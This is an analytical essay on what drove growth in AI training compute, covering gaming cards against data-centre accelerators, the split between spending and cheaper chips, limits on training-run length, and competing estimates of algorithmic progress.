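The table compares Nvidia's best gaming card with the GB300. Most of the numbers are Nvidia's published specifications. For the GB300's 32-bit speed, the table uses the speed of the closely related GB200, derived from HotHardware's figure for a rack of 72.

| | RTX 5090 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,999 at launch | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| 32-bit speed | 105 trillion FLOP/s | About 80 trillion FLOP/s |
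| 8-bit speed | 420–840 trillion FLOP/s | About 5,000 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 32 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 0.13 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 575 watts | 1,400 watts |

The gaming card is actually faster at 32-bit arithmetic, but the GB300 pulls ahead when both use their matrix units on shorter numbers.

Nine gaming cards have as much memory as one GB300, twice the total memory bandwidth and similar 8-bit speed. They cost about $18,000 at the launch price, although shops have often charged more. Even one H100, an older accelerator, cost $26,000 in 2025. Gaming cards offer more arithmetic and memory for the money, and GB300 buyers pay extra to have it all on one chip with fast links. But nine gaming cards can draw over 5,000 watts, and at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running them constantly would cost about $2,600 a year more than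 running the GB300.

The links between chips matter most for large models. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must store corrections and running averages along with the parameter itself. A model with a trillion parameters then needs 16,000 gigabytes, not counting the training examples in progress. That would fill 56 GB300s, which fit into a single group of 72. Each chip in the group can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia claims software and hardware upgrades allow Blackwell Ultra GB300 to dominate*. The same model would fill 500 gaming cards, spread over 63 machines with up to eight cards each, and most of the data would have to travel over an ordinary network.

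A cluster of gaming cards could in principle do every calculation that a frontier model needs, but it would spend so much time waiting that it would be too slow for training or for long agentic tasks. Frontier training also uses far more than one group of 72 chips. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* describes test runs on 10,240 GB300s and on 8,192 of Google's newest TPUs. Gaming cards remain a good choice for models that fit on one card, or for many small experiments that don't need to exchange data.

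Nvidia also restricts the use of its gaming cards by contract. In late 2017 it changed the licence for the software that runs its GeForce cards to ban their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The company said it didn't intend to stop researchers who used the cards on a smaller scale. The licence has little effect on frontier training, because the links between gaming cards are too slow for it anyway. It matters more for companies that want to serve small models cheaply, and it helps Nvidia charge them data-centre prices.

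### What consumers still pay for

AI chips have drawn on several designs that gamers paid for. The first TPU would have been three times as fast with a type of memory developed for graphics cards. High-bandwidth memory first reached the market in a gaming card, AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, in 2015. Since then, technology has also moved the other way. Nvidia put matrix units in data-centre chips in 2017 and in GeForce cards a year later, where they help sharpen the picture in games.

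Consumer spending has helped AI chips more in manufacturing. Nvidia, AMD and Google don't make their own chips. Path to Staff's *Unpacking AI* says that such companies rely on outside factories, which can cost up to $20 billion, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 70% of this business. Phone buyers paid for much of TSMC's progress. Apple's phones used its 5-nanometre process in 2020, so TSMC had gained experience from making chips for many millions of phones before Nvidia used refined versions of the process for the H100 in 2022 and then for Blackwell.

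Thompson and Spanuth describe the cycle that made this possible: better and cheaper chips attracted more industries, whose purchases paid for further improvement. AI companies could now finance much of that cycle themselves. In 2024 TSMC earned 51% of its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes processors for personal computers as well as AI chips, and 35% from smartphones. A $20 billion factory that lasts five years costs $4 billion a year, about 2% of what buyers spent on AI chips in 2025. This understates the burden, because TSMC needs several such factories and a lot of research, and much of the spending on AI chips ends up as Nvidia's profit. But it suggests that if people stopped buying phones and computers, AI chips would become more expensive and improve somewhat more slowly. The same collapse in 2005 would have done far more damage, because AI had no customers who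 could have paid for the factories.

Consumers may now lose from the split. In 2021 Thompson and Spanuth warned that computing was dividing into a "fast lane" with powerful specialised chips and a "slow lane" that depends on ordinary processors. Each customer who switches to specialised chips takes away money that would have improved the ordinary ones. Gaming cards are not in the slow lane yet, because they share so much with accelerators. But Nvidia released the RTX 5090 in January 2025, and in September 2026 HardverFokusz.hu reported that the next series of gaming cards might not arrive until 2027.

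## How much of the growth in training compute was bought with money

Between 2023 and 2025, yearly spending on AI chips grew fivefold, while the computing power each dollar bought roughly doubled. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in computing power sold. But companies use many of those chips to answer customers' questions, so total sales are a poor guide to the computing power used to train the best models. Estimating how much of that growth came from spending requires a similar breakdown of the training runs themselves.

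### Four factors in a training run

The compute that goes into a model is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × maximum speed per chip × length of the run × utilisation

Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and the model took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips run below their maximum speed because they wait for data and for one another, and the share of that speed they reach is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 68 days. Meta could have doubled the compute by using twice as many chips, or by running the same chips for 136 days.

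Epoch AI fitted a yearly growth rate to the first three factors, using models released since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The range in the table runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 500 resamplings of the data.

| Factor | Yearly growth | Range | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.52 | About 40% |
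| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.43 | About 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.34 | About 27% |

Each share is the factor's logarithm divided by the sum of all three, which is 1.29.

The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, but training compute grew 4.2 times a year (3.7 to 4.6). Most of the gap comes from missing data, because developers may publish the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Utilisation may explain a little more. It rose about 1.1 times a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which would account for 7% of the growth, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small.

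The result changes only modestly with the sample. Counting the five largest models instead of ten raises the share from extra chips to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6 times a year. A separate study of AI supercomputers, summarised in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, found that the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew about 1.6 times a year in the leading machines, so their total performance grew about 2.5 times a year. With runs lengthening at Epoch AI's rate, training compute would grow 3.8 times a year, close to the figure from the models.

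### Faster chips are not always cheaper

Cheaper hardware explains only part of the 27% of growth that came from faster chips, because a faster chip can also cost more. The doubling times that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data-centre chips imply that buyers paid for about a third of the gain in speed through higher prices. Removing that third leaves 18% of the growth for cheaper calculation. The other 82% came from buying more chips, running them for longer and paying more for each one.

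Longer training runs count as spending even if the developer already owns the chips. A chip used for another month to train one model can't be used for anything else that month, and it loses value in the meantime.

Two other calculations provide a check. The first compares the growth in training compute with the long-run improvement in computation per dollar, which Epoch AI puts at 1.35 times a year. The second starts from the growth in the cost of training runs, which *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated at 2.4 times a year.

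| Method | Cheaper calculation and other gains | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in chip speed, less the rise in chip prices | 18% | 82% |
| Calculation per dollar up 1.35× a year, compute up 4.2× | 21% | 79% |
| Cost of runs up 2.4× a year, compute up 4.2× | 39% | 61% |

Money's share is smaller in the last row because that row separates spending from every other gain, including better utilisation and the switch to shorter number formats, which the 1.35 figure leaves out. This row is also the least certain, since the 90% interval for cost growth, from 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, puts money's share between 49% and 75%. The true share could be even lower, because the cost data begin in late 2015, when compute was probably growing faster than 4.2 times a year. Across all three rows, money's share seems to be between half and four-fifths.

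Epoch AI reports a similar pattern over a longer period, with training compute growing by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending. Its regression on 428 notable models, listed with the same data, gives 4.7. The growth rate depends on which models one counts, as an earlier Epoch AI analysis showed.

| Models | Period | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
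| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The rows for the ten largest models exclude two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to a factor of 3.3 a year. This choice hardly changes how much of the growth is due to money and how much to hardware. If calculation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, cheaper chips account for 18% of growth at the highest of these growth rates and 25% at the lowest.

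### What the largest runs cost

A developer that buys a cluster uses it for many things, so only part of the purchase price belongs to any one model. Cottier and colleagues charged each run for the value its chips lost while it lasted:

cost of a run ≈ value of the hardware at the start × years in use × 0.32

The factor 0.32 comes from the pace at which newer chips make old ones less valuable. A three-month run on a $1 billion cluster therefore costs about $80 million, plus electricity. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, on hardware that cost about $800 million to buy. When Cottier and colleagues used rental prices instead, their cost estimates were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5 times a year. They projected that the largest run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

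Chips made up 44% of the cost on average, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. When only chip prices fall, the percentage drop in the cost of a training run is therefore less than half the percentage drop in chip prices.

The most recent estimates are lower than the projection, but the evidence for them is weaker. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, or about twofold a year, though the database covers only some models. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that GPT-6 Astra cost $500 million to $1 billion to train, based on 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 120 days at an assumed $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. Estimates based on rental prices tend to be double the cost, so the comparable figure is perhaps $250 million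 to $500 million. That is 6 to 13 times GPT-4's cost after three and a half years, compared with 21 times if costs had kept growing 2.4-fold a year.

Growth in company budgets hasn't slowed in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024.

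Most of this money doesn't go to the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts. The rest paid for smaller experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in remarks quoted by Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that this is because a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a large run.

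### The closed models of 2026

All these decompositions depend on how many chips a developer used and for how long, and the leading companies seldom publish either. The largest run in Epoch AI's list, which ends in September 2025, is xAI's Grok 4 at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders cannot say with confidence which models have exceeded it since.

Some models near the frontier apparently needed only a fifth of Grok 4's compute. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covered most of the Claude models released that year, so the largest ones could have used more.

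Denain and Wu's formula shows how little such a run would cost:

cost = FLOP ÷ (maximum speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million on H100-class chips at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The range of assumptions for ordinary training gives $120 million to $560 million. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Growth in the final training run may therefore no longer be a good measure of spending on better models. The 40% and 33% shares cover the years for which outsiders could estimate the inputs, and they may not hold for 2026.

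### If budgets had stayed at the 2012 level

Hinton's students trained AlexNet with 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on two gaming cards costing roughly $1,000. Suppose nobody had ever spent more than that on a training run. If computation per dollar improved by a factor of 1.35 a year for 14 years, the same budget in 2026 would buy 1.35¹⁴, or 67, times as much computation. The table uses Epoch AI's 90% interval for the rate of improvement and its list of past models.

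| Improvement in calculation per dollar | Gain since 2012 | Training compute in 2026 | Model with similar compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× a year | 23× | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | VGG19 (2014) |
| 1.35× a year | 67× | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | ResNet-200 (2016) |
| 1.47× a year | 220× | 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Inception v3 (2015) |
| 1.35× a year, plus tenfold from matrix units | 670× | 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP | BERT-Large (2018) |

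The first three models label photographs. BERT-Large analyses text but can't hold a conversation. Grok 4 used 16 million times as much compute as the central estimate and more than a million times as much as the highest.

The RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025, gives a rough check. At 30% of its peak 32-bit speed, it does about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in five and a half days, about as long as AlexNet took to train. That is half the central estimate, and the card costs more than the two that trained AlexNet in 2012, even after inflation. Using the card's matrix units could make up the difference in compute.

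A fairer objection is that $1,000 is a student's budget, and Google was already spending more in 2012. The 1,000 machines it used that year to train a network on internet images must have cost at least $1 million. But even $1 million, a thousand times AlexNet's budget, would give only 3 × 10²² FLOP by 2026 if spent on gaming cards. That equals the training compute of T5-11B, a Google language model from 2019, and is a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

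If budgets had grown as they did but calculation had stayed as expensive as in 2012, Grok 4's budget would have bought about 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2025, half of what GPT-4 used in early 2023. This assumes the central rate, at which chips had improved about 47-fold by then. Removing the tenfold gain from matrix units as well leaves 10²⁴ FLOP, which the Chinese company Baidu reached with ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December 2021. The frontier in mid-2025 would therefore have been some two to four years behind without cheaper chips, compared with six to eleven years behind without bigger budgets, depending on whether one starts from Google's budget or AlexNet's.

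Both experiments treat spending and chip prices as independent. But AI customers paid for much of the recent improvement in chips, so chips would probably have improved more slowly if budgets had stayed frozen at $1,000. The method also counts only compute, although programmers in 2026 could get far more out of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP than the designers of ResNet-200 did.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

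A third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer runs, but runs will eventually stop getting longer. A developer has to choose most of its chips and methods before a run begins, and if it waits a few months, it can start with better ones. Beyond a certain length, a run that starts later and finishes on the same day produces a better model.

The best length follows from a short calculation. Let g be the yearly rate at which chips and algorithms together improve, as a natural logarithm. A run of L years that ends on a fixed date uses the technology of L years earlier, so for a given outlay on chips its effective compute is proportional to:

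L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that calculation per dollar grows 1.35-fold, which makes g equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40. The best length is then 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

Training runs for the five largest language models at any time have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. On that trend they reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. By the same formula, a twelve-month run achieves only 6% less than a nine-month one. But a four-month run achieves about 80% of the maximum in less than half the time, so companies have a reason to stop well short of nine months. The 90 to 120 days that Infobae reports for Astra would fit that, though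 one run is weak evidence.

If runs stop lengthening and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 4.2 to about 2.7 times a year. To keep the old pace, developers would have to increase the number of chips per run by 2.6 times a year instead of 1.7. They can do this partly by linking several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and a run that grows faster than this takes a larger share of the world's supply each year. The industry could also build chips faster, but Epoch AI points out that AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Longer runs let developers get more compute from chips they already had, so once runs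 stop lengthening, further growth needs more money up front.

### Did cheap chips bring in the money?

These shares show which factors grew, but growth in one may have caused growth in another. Someone who thinks hardware prices set the pace could argue that spending rose because chips were cheap. AlexNet, for example, helped persuade Google to invest more in neural networks, and students couldn't have built it if it had cost $1 million instead of roughly $1,000.

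Compute in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 6.9 a year between 2010 and mid-2020, faster than it has since. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computing power available, so researchers could scale up quickly on existing hardware, and that growth slowed once runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) similarly points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games.

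The more developers spend on training, the harder it is to explain the growth in spending by falling prices alone. Computation became 1.35 times cheaper each year while spending per training run grew 2.4 times, so developers bought about 3.2 times as much computation per run each year. For falling prices alone to explain this, every 1% fall in price would have had to raise purchases by nearly 4%. It's more plausible that developers came to value the same computation more highly because larger models turned out to work better.

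Lenders have also committed money without waiting for cheaper chips. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, much of it arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. The models that impressed those lenders had cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic's compute spending kept multiplying when GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026.

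If cheap gaming cards started the boom a few years early, spending reached each level that much sooner, but this doesn't explain why spending has kept growing so fast.

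## Algorithms as a separate cause of progress

More money and cheaper chips let a developer do more calculation, while a better algorithm, or method of calculating, reaches the same result with less. If some undiscovered algorithm could produce human-level AI on the computers people already own, the arrival date would depend on when somebody found it. Computer prices and company budgets would then matter only if they sped up the search.

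### The claim that computers were already fast enough

John McCarthy disagreed with Moravec about this in 1976 and held his view for decades. Moravec recalls McCarthy joking that the necessary breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still believed that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

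McCarthy's best evidence was chess. A human player divides a position into parts, studies each one, then considers how they interact. Chess programs looked at the whole board and made up for the missing skill with extra computation, many millions of times as much in Deep Blue's case. McCarthy concluded that when a computer needs far more computation than a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. He considered Go, a board game that computers still played very badly in 2007, a clearer sign of this lack of understanding.

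Computers mastered Go nine years later, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. New ideas helped, such as judging positions with neural networks, but AlphaGo also used an exceptional amount of compute. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained on about 5 million games, according to Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to play that many. McCarthy could have argued, perhaps correctly, that DeepMind still hadn't found the efficient method, but DeepMind didn't need it to win. If researchers can succeed earlier with a wasteful program, the date doesn't depend on how little computation a perfect one would use.

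Yudkowsky made a more extreme claim in a conversation with AI researcher Richard Ngo: a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He wouldn't be surprised if people eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though he thought getting close might take a hundred or a thousand years. Even if he is right, someone would almost certainly build human-level AI on a bigger machine first.

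Yudkowsky's essay on biological forecasts gives some reasons to think brains are wasteful. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row when it recognises an object. It compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can replace a thousand simultaneous steps with a thousand very fast ones in a row, but a brain can't always replace sequential steps with simultaneous ones. Yudkowsky also estimated that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, and he doubted that evolution had made the brain's software much more efficient.

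The 286 probably has too little memory in any case, because it can address only 16 megabytes, which leaves little room for knowledge of the world. The more general argument is harder to settle. McCluskey wrote on Bayesian Investor that he thought AI researchers were converging on algorithms about as efficient as the brain functions that evolution has refined the longest. He took this as a sign that both are fairly close to the best possible. Neither man can show how far the brain falls short of the best possible algorithm, because nobody knows what that algorithm is.

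### A brain's algorithm on a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, worked out a more modest version in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card could run an AI that thinks at human speed and does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that researchers already knew how to build such an AI and had spent about three years making it efficient.

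Byrnes starts his estimate from the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying between 0.1 and 1 signal a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. He thinks one FLOP is enough to handle each signal, so he estimates that the brain does at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

Like Moravec, Byrnes expects a program needn't imitate each neuron, so the true requirement should be much lower. He compares this with software that lets a PC run games written for the Super Nintendo, a console from 1990 with a 3-megahertz processor. Copying the console's behaviour perfectly took a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but less exact copies played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs. Byrnes would therefore cut his estimate for the brain by a factor of perhaps 100, but he admits he has no justification for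 that number.

Memory is a bigger problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the card's 24, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He still kept his 75% estimate. He had argued earlier that a person uses only a small part of this stored information at any moment.

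A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies full blocks of numbers. Most synapses are silent at any given time, so a program organised like a brain would leave much of the card idle. Another critic, Jacob Cannell, argued that training such an AI would take about 1,000 GPUs because each has limited memory. At the RTX 4090's launch price of $1,599, they would cost about $1.6 million, too much for a household but little for a company.

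People also learn with surprisingly little computation. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a brain does about 6 × 10²² FLOP in its first 20 years. Grok 4 used about 8,000 times as much in training, and it can't do everything an educated 20-year-old can. Even if the brain is a hundred times faster, as Sandberg estimates, Grok 4 used 80 times as much computation. This is the best reason to think that AI is held back by a lack of ideas, because it shows that a much more efficient way of learning exists.

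A child, however, starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes thinks a small team could reproduce the important parts of this inheritance by trial and error. If he is wrong, researchers may have to do much of evolution's work themselves, at a cost nobody can estimate well. His greatest doubt is that they will miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with much larger computers, in which case spending would again help determine when human-level AI arrives.

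### How to measure a better algorithm

For any fixed result, the gain in algorithmic efficiency is a ratio:

efficiency gain = compute needed by the old method ÷ compute needed by the new method

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an average efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques as part of the gain, along with better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer for this reason. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes a large part of the gain to data, but it relies on its author's experience and offers no detailed evidence. The distinction affects who can produce the gains, because anyone can copy a published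 algorithm, while a good dataset may take a large budget to collect or a lot of compute to generate.

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well the models predicted the next word in standard texts and fitted a formula that separates the effect of compute from the effect of the year. The compute needed for a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose almost threefold each year. Their data cover pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

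Epoch AI's study of December 2025 includes both kinds of training because it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that:

score = k × log(compute) + b

Here b represents the quality of a model's methods, and k is the number of points that extra compute adds when the methods stay the same. As an invented example, suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points, and scores at a fixed amount of compute rise by 8 points a year. Better methods are then worth 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as much compute each year. The study's actual estimate is about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, which the researchers estimated from just 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama.

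*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a much higher figure. It sorts models released between 2023 and 2025 by their score on a combined index of ten tests and finds the least compute any model had needed to reach each score by each date. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and about 60-fold in a weighted average.

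Estimates of algorithmic progress at single score levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The highest is for a level that Grok 3 reached first, using an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, although nobody had improved algorithms that much in a week. Removing single models left most of the estimates high, and MIRI's author settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Even a commenter who thought the method unreliable expected the compute needed for one high score to fall 13-fold in the following year.

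Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models instead of training them. They took prices from April 2024 to October 2025 out of archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model used on a test. Their largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on a set of difficult science questions. They then fitted:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

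The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. β₂ is how fast the price of a given score falls. The analysis used open models, which any company can run and sell, to separate better methods from shrinking profit margins. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices left a gain of about threefold a year.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What has to stay equal | Period | Yearly gain |
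|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy at labelling photographs | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Accuracy at predicting text | 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Score on the capabilities index | Recent models | About 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | Score on an index of ten tests | 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score, by cost of running | 2024–2025 | About 3× |

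MIRI's figure is so high partly because it measures catching up. Once a large model exists, other developers can train a smaller one on its answers (distillation), and they know that the result is possible. The first developer to reach a new level has neither advantage, so a 60-fold gain for followers doesn't mean that the best models improve as if they had 60 times the compute. The date of the first human-level AI depends more on progress at the frontier than on how fast followers catch up.

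Reasoning models also raise MIRI's figure, because MIRI doesn't count the extra computation they use to answer. Newer models may also score higher because their developers prepared for the tests. Ho and colleagues' estimate has the opposite fault, since it leaves out post-training. A reader of Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argued that any measure of efficiency should include post-training, because a small model with post-training can match a much larger one without it.

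Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three similar estimates: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, the threefold gain from falling prices, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their similarity is weaker confirmation than it appears, because one concerns training and another concerns running a finished model, and a method can make one more efficient without helping the other. The price study's average also combines very different rates. Before any adjustment for hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on the science questions and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

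A range of three to six times a year seems reasonable for the frontier, though the truth could lie well outside it. With training compute growing 4.2 times a year, and money accounting for 61% to 82% of that growth, the logarithms give these shares of the growth in effective compute:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms | Money | Cheaper calculation and other hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
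| 3× | 43% | 35–46% | 10–22% |
| 6× | 56% | 27–36% | 8–17% |

Algorithms therefore contributed about as much as money, or more, and cheaper calculation contributed the least. But the table is based on the assumptions that the three inputs are independent and that a better method is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. Chess programs show why the second assumption can fail.

### Old and new chess programs

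In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano used experiments he had commissioned to compare Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, from 2016. He avoided later versions of Stockfish because they rely on neural networks, and a test of playing strength would not count the compute used to train them.

With Stockfish's algorithms, a team could have won in 1995 while spending about a fiftieth of what the actual winner spent on computing. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, it could have spent far less than a thousandth. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for at most 36% of the combined saving. The fifty-fold improvement in software was also slow, at roughly 22% a year over about two decades.

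Matching the best chess programs of 2015, however, requires the new algorithms. Extra compute helps an old program less and less, and no practical amount would bring it up to that level. Measuring the new algorithms by how much compute they save therefore gives an absurdly large number.

Christiano's two answers are compatible because they address different questions. Compute usually seems more important when we look back and ask how little of it today's methods would need to repeat an old result. Algorithms seem more important when we look forward and ask what old methods could achieve with more compute. Forecasting human-level AI involves the forward-looking question. If today's methods are like Stockfish on 1995 hardware, with much room to improve, more compute may be enough. If they are like Fritz on 2015 hardware, the date depends on an algorithmic discovery.

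Other commenters disagreed about how general this pattern is. One asked whether ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Another replied that every algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, and that new algorithms help mainly by extending this range. He would credit most of the progress to compute, because researchers had soon found methods that could use each increase. AlexNet fits his account, since its design already existed when the hardware arrived. But researchers may not always find the next method so quickly.

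### Whether algorithms depend on compute

Algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware in several fields of computing, which would be a strange coincidence if the two were unrelated. McCluskey reports on Bayesian Investor that Hanson thought the most plausible explanation was that better hardware causes better algorithms. McCluskey also stressed the value of faster experiments, and thought researchers could have found AlphaGo Zero's method by trial and error with 2015 knowledge and 2020 hardware.

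McCluskey also doubted that algorithms and hardware generally improve at similar rates. People rarely study algorithmic progress in fields where it has stalled, so the published cases may be unusually good. He suspected that progress in sorting, file compression and database searches had become unimportant compared with progress in hardware. If so, algorithms don't necessarily improve as fast as hardware, because some problems have no better methods left to find.

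Experiments with language models provide better evidence that algorithms depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues' results imply for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without the important inventions of the period and measured the difference. The inventions together explained less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature contributed less than a further tenfold, which left at least 99.5% of the 22,000-fold multiple unexplained.

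MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the team's explanation, which is that the most valuable inventions save more compute as models grow. The main one was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. If errors fall with compute C as C^(−α) under the old method and as C^(−β) under the new one, then:

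efficiency gain ∝ C^(β/α − 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1.3 times α and the methods are equally good at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The new method is then 16 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 250 times as efficient at 10²⁴. If training compute grows 4.2 times a year, measured efficiency grows by a factor of 4.2^0.3, or about 1.5, each year, even if nobody invents anything new. This gain would appear in statistics as algorithmic progress, although the developer got it by buying more chips.

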